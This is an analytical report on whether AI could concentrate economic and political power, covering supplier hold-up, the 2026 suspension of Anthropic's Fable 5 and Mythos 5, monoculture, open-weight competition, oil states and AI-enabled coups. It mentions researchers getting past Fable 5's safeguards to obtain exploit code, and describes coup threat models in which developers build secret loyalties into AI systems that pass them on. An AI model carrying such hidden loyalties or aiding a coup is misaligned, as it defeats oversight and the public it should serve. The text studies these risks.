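The third step relies on what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a company replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. Once the staff have gone, the supplier could raise its price to nearly $10 million, or more if hiring people again would be expensive. A rival that offered equally good AI for $3 million would prevent most of this increase. Carvalho's argument therefore works only if the leading suppliers collude or the government keeps rivals out.

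The fourth step would give the United States an unusual weapon, because the American complex could in effect call a strike in any country where AI did much of the office work. Carvalho expects other rich democracies to be tempted to rely on American AI, as they partly rely on American defence. Poorer countries would have even less bargaining power, unless they controlled scarce minerals. They would also struggle to tax the suppliers, because an AI company could charge its local subsidiaries for using intellectual property held in a tax haven and so report little profit locally.

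Carvalho cites early signs of this process, such as the announcement at the White House in January 2025 of Stargate, a $500 billion private venture to build AI data centres. But companies and governments have cooperated closely on railways, oil and aircraft without absorbing most of the economy. The process would also require officials and executives to keep wanting the same things.

Carvalho considers an alternative in which AGI is cheap to build and run, which he thought had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model, R1, in January 2025. If small organisations could run AGI on their own computers, threats to cut off access would achieve little, and every country could have its own system. Concentration might still return. Running AGI could require a lot of computing power even if training it did not, or governments could restrict cheap models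 for security reasons and so protect the leading companies from competition. Profits might also go to the companies that build popular applications. During the internet boom of the 1990s, investors expected suppliers of network equipment such as Cisco to make the most money, but Google, Facebook and Amazon did better.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government order removed two of the world's most capable AI models from use worldwide for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending against cyberattacks.

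Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, according to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI cited in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

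At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before the company could give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the ban covered even its own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It last got a reply at 9:57 p.m., about four and a half hours after the letter arrived, and the next attempt produced an error message recommending an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

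The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

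On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. The partners included more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

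Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that as part of the settlement Anthropic promised to search for and deal with security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials when it found malicious use. It also said it would give officials earlier access to important new models and provide computing power for government tests. The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

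### Who lost what, and what they could use instead

Ordinary customers lost Fable 5 for less than 19 days, after having it for only three, so few could have reorganised their work around it. Some had already started, though. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software project that had been making solid progress but stopped because Opus was much less accurate at the task. Legion LegalTech, the company that sued the government, used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada.

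Losing access mattered more to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, because they wanted to use Mythos 5 to find weaknesses before attackers did. American organisations had priority when access returned. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through Glasswing. The order applied to a French engineer protecting a hospital but, as Christakis points out, not to an American criminal with no foreign accomplices.

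Customers could still use Anthropic's other models and those of OpenAI and Google. Those who wanted to avoid American suppliers could use Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek thought its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, and Gordon compares it with American models from February and March. V4 cost $3.48 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), against $50 for Fable 5. Customers with routine work could switch and save money, but those who needed Fable 5's extra ability had no full replacement.

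### What the suspension proves

The suspension proves that one government can remove a frontier model from the whole world within hours, without consulting its allies. It is much weaker evidence that governments use AI the way Germany used trade in Hirschman's account. Christakis argues that Washington was not trying to put pressure on Europe. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans, and seem to have turned to export controls because no other law let them stop it as quickly. Export law applies to foreigners, which would explain why the order did too. Anthropic made concessions, rather than a foreign government.

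Americans lost the models only because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality. Their loss of access probably shortened the suspension, since American customers and companies had reason to complain. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could exclude foreigners while Americans keep their access. Something close to this already happened in late June, when Mythos 5 was partially restored and the first organisations to get it back were American.

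The legal basis for such orders is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that using software over the internet is not an export, as long as the supplier does not hand over the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly notes that a user of Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The government could reply that rivals can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a small group of countries, including China and Russia, even though the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

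The government did not need a court to agree with it first, though. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported after the settlement that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first because the government asked it to.

The case supports part of Carvalho's mechanism, because it brought Anthropic and the security agencies closer together and showed that officials can decide who gets the best models. But Carvalho expected governments to push safety aside so that companies could move faster, whereas here officials stopped a profitable product on safety grounds. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, which suggests that the company and the state had not merged.

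The threat of withdrawal may have larger effects than the suspension itself. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. After the June order, politicians across the French political spectrum called for European AI. American influence would shrink if enough countries built alternatives, so a government that wants lasting power over its customers has a reason to cut them off only rarely.

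### When many institutions run the same model

Dependence on a few suppliers could do harm even if none of them abused its position, because institutions that use the same model also share its mistakes. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same three employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the employers make their mistakes independently, about one person will be rejected by all three. If they all use the same model and therefore reject the same people, 100 will be. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but the shared model concentrates them on the same 100 people instead of spreading them across many applicants.

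Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than any of its users would be alone. If two companies take turns hiring from the same pool and use the same ranking, the second company gets the next person on that list, errors included. A less accurate ranking of its own might have picked out a good candidate whom the shared one overlooked. Each company may still prefer the more accurate algorithm whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to give it up.

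Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect, because their models can still fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. Marciniak adds that models with different names may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, so one breakdown could stop several at once.

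Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but many organisations needed days to repair their machines. A fault in a shared AI model could be harder to notice. If thousands of banks used a model that underestimated the same kind of risk, they might not discover the error until they all lost money in the same recession.

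A shared system also has advantages. A developer that finds a dangerous error can correct it for everyone at once, whereas separate systems would each need their own repair. Monoculture is most dangerous where simultaneous failures are much worse than scattered ones. For example, a city with ten hospitals can cope if one is disrupted, because the other nine can take its patients, but not if all ten are disrupted at the same time.

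### Whether the leaders can keep their position

In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib reject the claim that AI is a natural monopoly, a common reason for expecting lasting concentration. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several, such as a town's water supply, where a second set of pipes would be wasteful. Training an AI model resembles laying pipes in that it costs the same however many people use the result.

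Competition is less wasteful in a larger market. Suppose a leading model costs $5 billion to train and customers spend $200 billion a year on AI. Five companies that each train a model would together spend $20 billion more than a monopolist. That is a tenth of sales, and competition would probably save customers more by keeping prices down. If training cost $50 billion, the extra spending would equal all $200 billion of sales, and the market could not support five companies. Rising training costs therefore lead to monopoly only if they grow faster than spending on AI.

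AI might also make it easier to switch suppliers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a phone assistant that repairs a slow internet connection by combining agents based on Claude, GPT and Qwen. If agents from different companies can work together, customers could replace them one at a time. An AGI could also do much of the tedious work of moving a company's data and procedures to a new supplier.

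Open-weight models are the main practical check on the leading companies, because no supplier or government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. These models have improved quickly. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, and British and American government institutes tested its hacking abilities a week later. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. On a separate test with 41 recent software flaws, the best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had all of that ability.

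Competition no longer comes only from China. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). Each successful task would therefore cost about an eighth as much with Ergo, provided the customer could tell which attempts had failed.

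Competition has very quickly lowered the price of any given level of AI ability. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) estimated that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. The price of the best model available has changed much less. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens when OpenAI released it in 2023, and Fable 5 cost $50 in June 2026.

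How much power the leading AI companies keep depends on whether being a few months behind matters. A translation service needs a model that translates well, and once open models can do that, a better one adds little. A bank defending itself against hackers may need a model at least as good as theirs. If AGI speeds up AI research, a short lead could become a long one, because the leader could use its better model to build the next. Open models are therefore a strong answer to the claim that a few companies will control ordinary office work, but a weaker one where only the best model is good enough.

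The supply of free models is not guaranteed either. Companies that give models away still have to pay for training, and may stop when the cost rises. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict future releases, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that had relied on these models would keep the copies they had but fall further behind every month.

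Anyone who runs an open-weight model still needs chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. That is more than 40 times the memory of a good laptop, and a country that wanted to offer the model to millions of people would need large data centres. A second source of chips may be developing. DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). If Huawei could make enough to export, other countries could choose between American and Chinese suppliers. They might trust neither, but each supplier would have less power over them if the other was willing to sell.

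## Whether rulers and owners would still need everyone else

People might lose their influence even if their country could buy AI from competing suppliers, none of which could dictate terms. Rulers have always needed others to work, pay taxes and fight, and business owners have needed staff and customers. If machines took over those roles, rulers and owners might have much less reason to care what anyone else wanted.

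### What counts as concentrated power

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Power concentration is a small group's gain of influence over others that those others cannot check or reverse. Four questions help to decide whether a case qualifies:

- What kind of power does the group have? It may be economic, political or military, or it may be control over what people know and believe.
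- How few people hold it?
- Can others check it, for example by voting, suing, striking or refusing to carry out orders?
- Can others take it back later?

Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power extreme if one actor or a small group severely disempowers most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. The world is some way from this. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections, but also over two billion in electoral democracies, and notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP.

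A society can be more unequal in wealth than in power, or the reverse. An heiress with $10 billion can buy a football club and a lot of political advertising, but she cannot have her neighbour arrested. Senior Soviet officials owned very little by comparison, yet they could send people to labour camps. Still, money often turns into power, for instance through lobbying.

A government can also have great central authority and still be removable. In 1940 Parliament gave the British government control over almost any person or property it needed for the war, and postponed the general election. But Parliament could still bring down the government, as it had just done to Neville Chamberlain's, and voters removed Winston Churchill in 1945. The important question is whether the means of removing the people in charge still work. This can be hard to judge from outside, because a country may keep holding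 elections long after they have stopped deciding who governs.

### The shared argument

Several writers make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them. People do the work, pay the taxes and fill the army, and they can sometimes withhold all three.
2. AGI and robots could do most of this instead.
3. Rulers and owners would then have less reason to spend money on people's education, health and pay, and people would have less to threaten them with.
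4. Votes, laws and property rights would not protect people for long on their own, because they depend on officials, judges, police and soldiers to enforce them.
5. Competition would punish any government or company that kept spending on people it did not need.
6. People who had lost their influence could not win it back, because strikes and uprisings would no longer hurt anyone powerful.

History partly supports the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for taxes and soldiers. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, after millions of men without it had served in the First World War. But need is not the whole explanation. Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire while slave labour was still making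 planters rich, and most of the campaigners for abolition were not protecting their own incomes.

Replacing people would take robots as well as AGI. Software alone could run a tax office but not arrest anyone or unload a ship, so some people would keep their leverage until machines could do physical work cheaply. The claim about votes and laws is the most doubtful part of the argument. A constitution has no effect unless people act on it, but people have often done so when it did not benefit them.

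### Three versions

Kulveit and colleagues give the broadest version. People influence large systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They describe how it could weaken in three areas:

- In the economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so businesses mostly make what people want. People can spend because they earn. If wages dried up, businesses might increasingly sell to other businesses run by AI.
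- In culture, a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems could go on spreading such a belief however badly its human followers fared.
- In the state, AI could generate most of the tax revenue, do the work of the police and army, and draft laws too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible futures. In relative disempowerment, people are well off but decide very little. They compare this with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people could not afford necessities because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that government support would restore people's influence, because everyone would depend on the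 government for an income and it would need very little from them.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine think powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money, usually as taxes or profits, and because they affect whether those in power stay there. AGI would remove the financial reason. A common objection is that some jobs will survive because customers prefer a human. Drago and Laine agree that most parents will want human teachers, but doubt that a government would keep funding schools once it earned nothing from educated citizens.

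They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022 taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other governments came to rely that heavily on AI companies, their incentives would probably be changing. This test is useful because governments already publish the figures.

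Carvalho's second mechanism starts from the theory that European elites shared wealth and power during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared riots, strikes and revolution. AI would weaken that motive by making workers unnecessary and unrest easier to suppress. The rich could also withdraw from everyone else. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars and pays cooks, cleaners and gardeners, and the state taxes these transactions. With good enough robots, the family could use the factory to make machines that grew its food and cleaned its house. It would hardly need to trade with anyone, and the state would have little to tax.

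The three versions predict different outcomes. Drago and Laine expect states and companies to hold power, probably under human direction for at least a while. This is closer to Carvalho's ruling elite than to the general loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But Drago and Laine imagine a rich government that does not need its citizens, while Carvalho's government cannot raise enough money to look after them. Citizens who kept the vote could force a rich government to support them, but they could not get much from one that was short of money.

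### Oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from a natural resource instead of from taxing their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and they are the closest existing test of Drago and Laine's version of the argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere.

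But comparisons between countries can mislead. A badly run dictatorship may drive away every other industry and leave only oil to export, in which case dictatorship causes the reliance on oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using records that in some cases go back to 1800. They found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and may even have become slightly more democratic.

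Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that, in the same data, oil did hinder democracy from about 1980 onward. Foreign companies had controlled much of the world's oil until governments nationalised it, mostly in the 1970s. If nationalisation explains the change, resource wealth does political damage when the money goes straight to the government. AI might then be most dangerous to democracy where the state owns the AI companies or takes most of their profits, although those states could also best afford to support people without jobs.

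Much seems to depend on what a country was like before it became rich. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known example, had a stable democracy and honest officials long before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway is a weaker counterexample than it looks. If oil brings in about 30% of the government's revenue, the rest has to come from elsewhere, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work. A government with AGI might not need its people for either revenue or labour.

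Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a more revealing comparison. Each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report these figures, argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970, during a left-wing rebellion.

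If Eibl and Hertog are right, rulers can have good reason to look after people whose taxes they do not need. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can return to repression once the threat has passed, and that AI would make threats easier to spot. They add that oil eventually runs out, so rulers have a reason to develop other industries, and that even an oil state needs people to run it. The oil analogy also has a weakness that favours optimists, because many countries found oil when their institutions were young or weak, whereas the United States, which leads in AI, has held elections for over two centuries.

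### Serfs, samurai and pensioners

Serfs were indispensable but had very little power. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, which made the survivors' work much more valuable. England's Parliament passed a law in 1351 to hold down wages, but they rose anyway, and serfdom faded over the next two centuries. In much of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of workers later tied peasants more firmly to the land.

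The lords needed peasants in both places. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explain in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) that when labor is scarce, workers are more worth coercing but also have better alternatives if they can get away. Being needed therefore protects people only if they can withhold what others need. This weakens the claim that need explains good treatment, but people whom nobody needs may be even worse off, since even a brutal lord had to leave his peasants enough food to work. Carvalho adds that lords had customary obligations to the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths they lived among, and thinks feudalism might look humane beside a society whose elite had no such ties.

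Japan's samurai, the country's hereditary warriors, stopped being needed after 1868, as a new government built an army of conscripts with modern rifles. In 1876 the government ended privileges that had lasted for centuries, replacing the samurai's hereditary payments with bonds and banning most of them from carrying swords in public. Some rebelled the next year, and the conscripts defeated them. Many samurai later did well as officials, officers and teachers, but only because the country needed people for those jobs.

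By contrast, the treatment of pensioners suggests that governments will support people they don't need as workers or soldiers. Most pensioners have stopped working, few could fight, and they cost governments a great deal. Yet the official poverty rate among Americans aged 65 and over fell from about 35% in 1959 to around 10% by the end of the century, largely because of Social Security, the public pension system. When George W. Bush proposed moving part of it into private accounts in 2005, neither house of Congress ever voted on the plan, although his party controlled both. Carvalho himself treats ending Social Security as politically impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that elites will dismantle pensions once they no longer need workers.

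Votes can evidently take the place of economic usefulness for at least one group, pensioners. But pensioners live in a society that still needs most of its other members. Younger workers defend pensions too, because they expect to grow old and do not want to support their parents alone. A government that cancelled elections to cut pensions would also face strikes by workers it still needed. Nobody has seen how long elections would last if the whole population, like pensioners, had votes but was not needed for its work.

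The order of events may matter more than any of these cases. Mass unemployment would probably come before robot armies, so people would lose their jobs while they could still vote and human soldiers still carried most of the weapons. They would have some years to secure their position. Whether they used that time would depend partly on whether they realised their influence was about to shrink.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

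If rulers share wealth because they fear revolt, it matters whether AI makes revolt less likely. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence, from a study of facial recognition in China. The study combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, about 28,000 of which security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. Roughly a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as a threat to organise a boycott.

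Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of it in the following three months.

Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because the places that expect the most unrest buy the most of it. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather and which no official controls. For days when unrest was breaking out somewhere in China, they identified the local weather conditions that made it more likely to spread. They then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution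 cameras reduced it by about half.

Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools. This suggests the result does not simply reflect better-run places buying more technology. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the 95% interval runs from almost nothing to about a half. Local governments also chose how much to buy, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

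A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology replaced some of the people who watch the streets and increased the demand for people who analyze the results. Later AI could do much of that desk work too. Spending on political control also helped pay for technology that other customers then bought. Companies that won their first facial recognition contract after local unrest released about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses.

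### Seizing power with fewer people

The changes described so far could happen without anyone planning them. A coup is a deliberate and illegal seizure of power. AI could make one easier long before it replaced most workers, because it would only have to replace the people who could stop the coup by refusing to take part.

Past coups have often failed because people refused to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a politician named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers held a general strike. He gave up after four days.

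A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be betrayed. Suppose a plot fails if anyone involved betrays it, and each person has a 1% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 200 people has only a 13% chance of escaping betrayal, while one that needs ten has a 90% chance. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which real conspirators do not. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so a coup that looks successful can quickly gain supporters. But plotters still have to persuade soldiers that the coup will succeed, which they would not have to do with machines that obeyed them.

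Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which a small group could gain the obedience it needed:

- A head of state could openly order military and government AI systems that were loyal to him personally instead of to the law.
- Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that appeared to serve everyone. These systems might then help to train their successors and pass the loyalty on.
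- A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

80,000 Hours adds that an attacker might hack many military systems at once, and that a coup may not need a large force. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

There are good reasons to doubt that an AI-enabled coup is imminent. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and armies have good reason to test autonomous weapons carefully before relying on them. A plotter would also have to trust the AI not to turn on him. Even a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one government. The danger would grow if rivalry between great powers led armies to rush such systems into use, or if one developer's AI became so advanced that nobody else could inspect it properly.

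Changes in weapons have sometimes concentrated power and sometimes spread it. A chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* on the social contract describes research on the ancient world by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry forces, and power spread more widely. Drago and Laine fear that autonomous drones will concentrate power as bronze did. But drones are cheap, and small groups could also use them against a government, so they could instead spread power as iron did. The outcome might depend on whether drones work well alone or need expensive AI and satellites to direct them.

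### A supplier that refused the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US government tried to punish the AI company Anthropic for limiting how it could use Claude, the company's AI model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. These are the uses that would most reduce a government's need for cooperative police officers and soldiers.

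The government went far beyond switching to another supplier. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

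Anthropic went to court in two places, with different results. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled in the company's favour in California on 26 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic had also petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington on 9 March, under a 2018 law on supply chain security. On 8 April three judges there refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they accepted Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm".

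According to MeriTalk, the appeals court judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges interfering in how the military obtains vital AI during a war. They were still sceptical of the company at a hearing in May, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic's side argued that if a model did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it.

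The California court ruled for Anthropic again in August and blocked the blacklist. It called the evidence the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim". At the end of August, Axios expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case was still undecided.

The dispute gives some support to both sides of the argument about power. The government could not simply command a private company to serve every purpose, and a judge overruled the president. But the government tried to cut the company off from much of its business, which might make the next supplier less willing to refuse. The appeals judges also gave the government more leeway because of a war, and a government that wanted fewer limits could usually point to some emergency.

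One supplier's refusal also achieves little if another will accept the job. If all the leading companies refused together, they could veto an elected government's decisions, and voters could not easily check that power. Many people might welcome a veto on mass surveillance but object if the same companies refused to help enforce a tax on AI profits.

### What might still restrain the powerful

Critics say these scenarios leave out the resistance that people would presumably put up to losing their influence. Some of it could come from the powerful. 80,000 Hours points out that most of today's politicians, generals and billionaires would lose if one small group took everything. Rivalry of this kind has often limited rulers, but it does not always help people further down. King John accepted the limits in Magna Carta in 1215 because his barons were strong enough to make him, but much of it protected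 only free men, and a large part of the population was unfree. Rivals later extended rights to more people when they wanted ordinary people's votes or service. An elite that needed neither might divide power among only a few hundred people.

Courts have no army but can still restrain a government, as the California judge did. Officials obey them partly on principle and partly because voters and other officials would react if they did not. Those pressures would not restrain an AI system that carried out a minister's orders, so its developers would have to build in a requirement to obey court rulings. Governments could include this requirement quite easily, but a minister who wanted fewer obstacles would have a reason to leave it out.

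Widespread ownership of capital would give people an income that did not depend on their work, and a large group of owners would be harder to ignore than a large group of unemployed people. Norway aims to spend about 3% of its fund each year, which at $300,000 per person comes to $9,000. This is too little to replace a Norwegian wage, though it could grow a great deal if AGI made capital much more productive. Capital ownership is a good answer to the fear that people will have no income, but a poorer one to the fear that the law will stop protecting them, because ownership is itself a legal right that somebody has to enforce. The samurai received bonds in place of their old payments, and inflation destroyed much of the bonds' value within a few years.

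AI could help citizens as well as rulers. It could explain a 2,000-page law, uncover corruption, or help a million people agree on a demand. Drago and Laine welcome such tools but expect AI to replace workers before the tools are ready. Organising also works better when people have something to withhold, such as their labour. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), found that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people and were more likely to persuade soldiers and police to change sides. Better organisation might bring out larger crowds, but they could not win over security forces made up of machines that do not respond to persuasion.

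Developers could, however, build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. A human soldier may obey such an order out of fear, but every copy of a system that reliably followed the law would refuse it. In that respect, an AI army could be safer than a human one. This would work only if nobody could secretly retrain the system and several independent groups could inspect it.

An AI system that refused only unlawful orders would still carry out any order the law allowed. In 1933 the German parliament voted to let Hitler's government make laws without it, after that government had arrested or intimidated many of his opponents. A system that followed the letter of the law might have accepted the result. The Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and a system that refused only unlawful orders would have complied with the whole request.

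## How the harms could reinforce each other worldwide

Several harms that a country could manage one at a time might overwhelm it if they happened at once. For example, a competent and trusted government can usually do something about rising unemployment, but it would find this much harder if nobody believed its statistics and hackers kept shutting down its benefit offices.

Bales turns this worry into a threat model, which he calls a polycrisis. It has three premises:

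1. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, lower wages and concentrated wealth.
2. These harms will interact, and together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause a catastrophe, or to amount to one.

Bales is concerned with existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential, as extinction or a permanent dystopian dictatorship would. His threshold is higher than the one in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. He starts from a world much like today's, in which many governments and companies share power, people can still follow the pace of change, and no AI system seeks unlimited resources.

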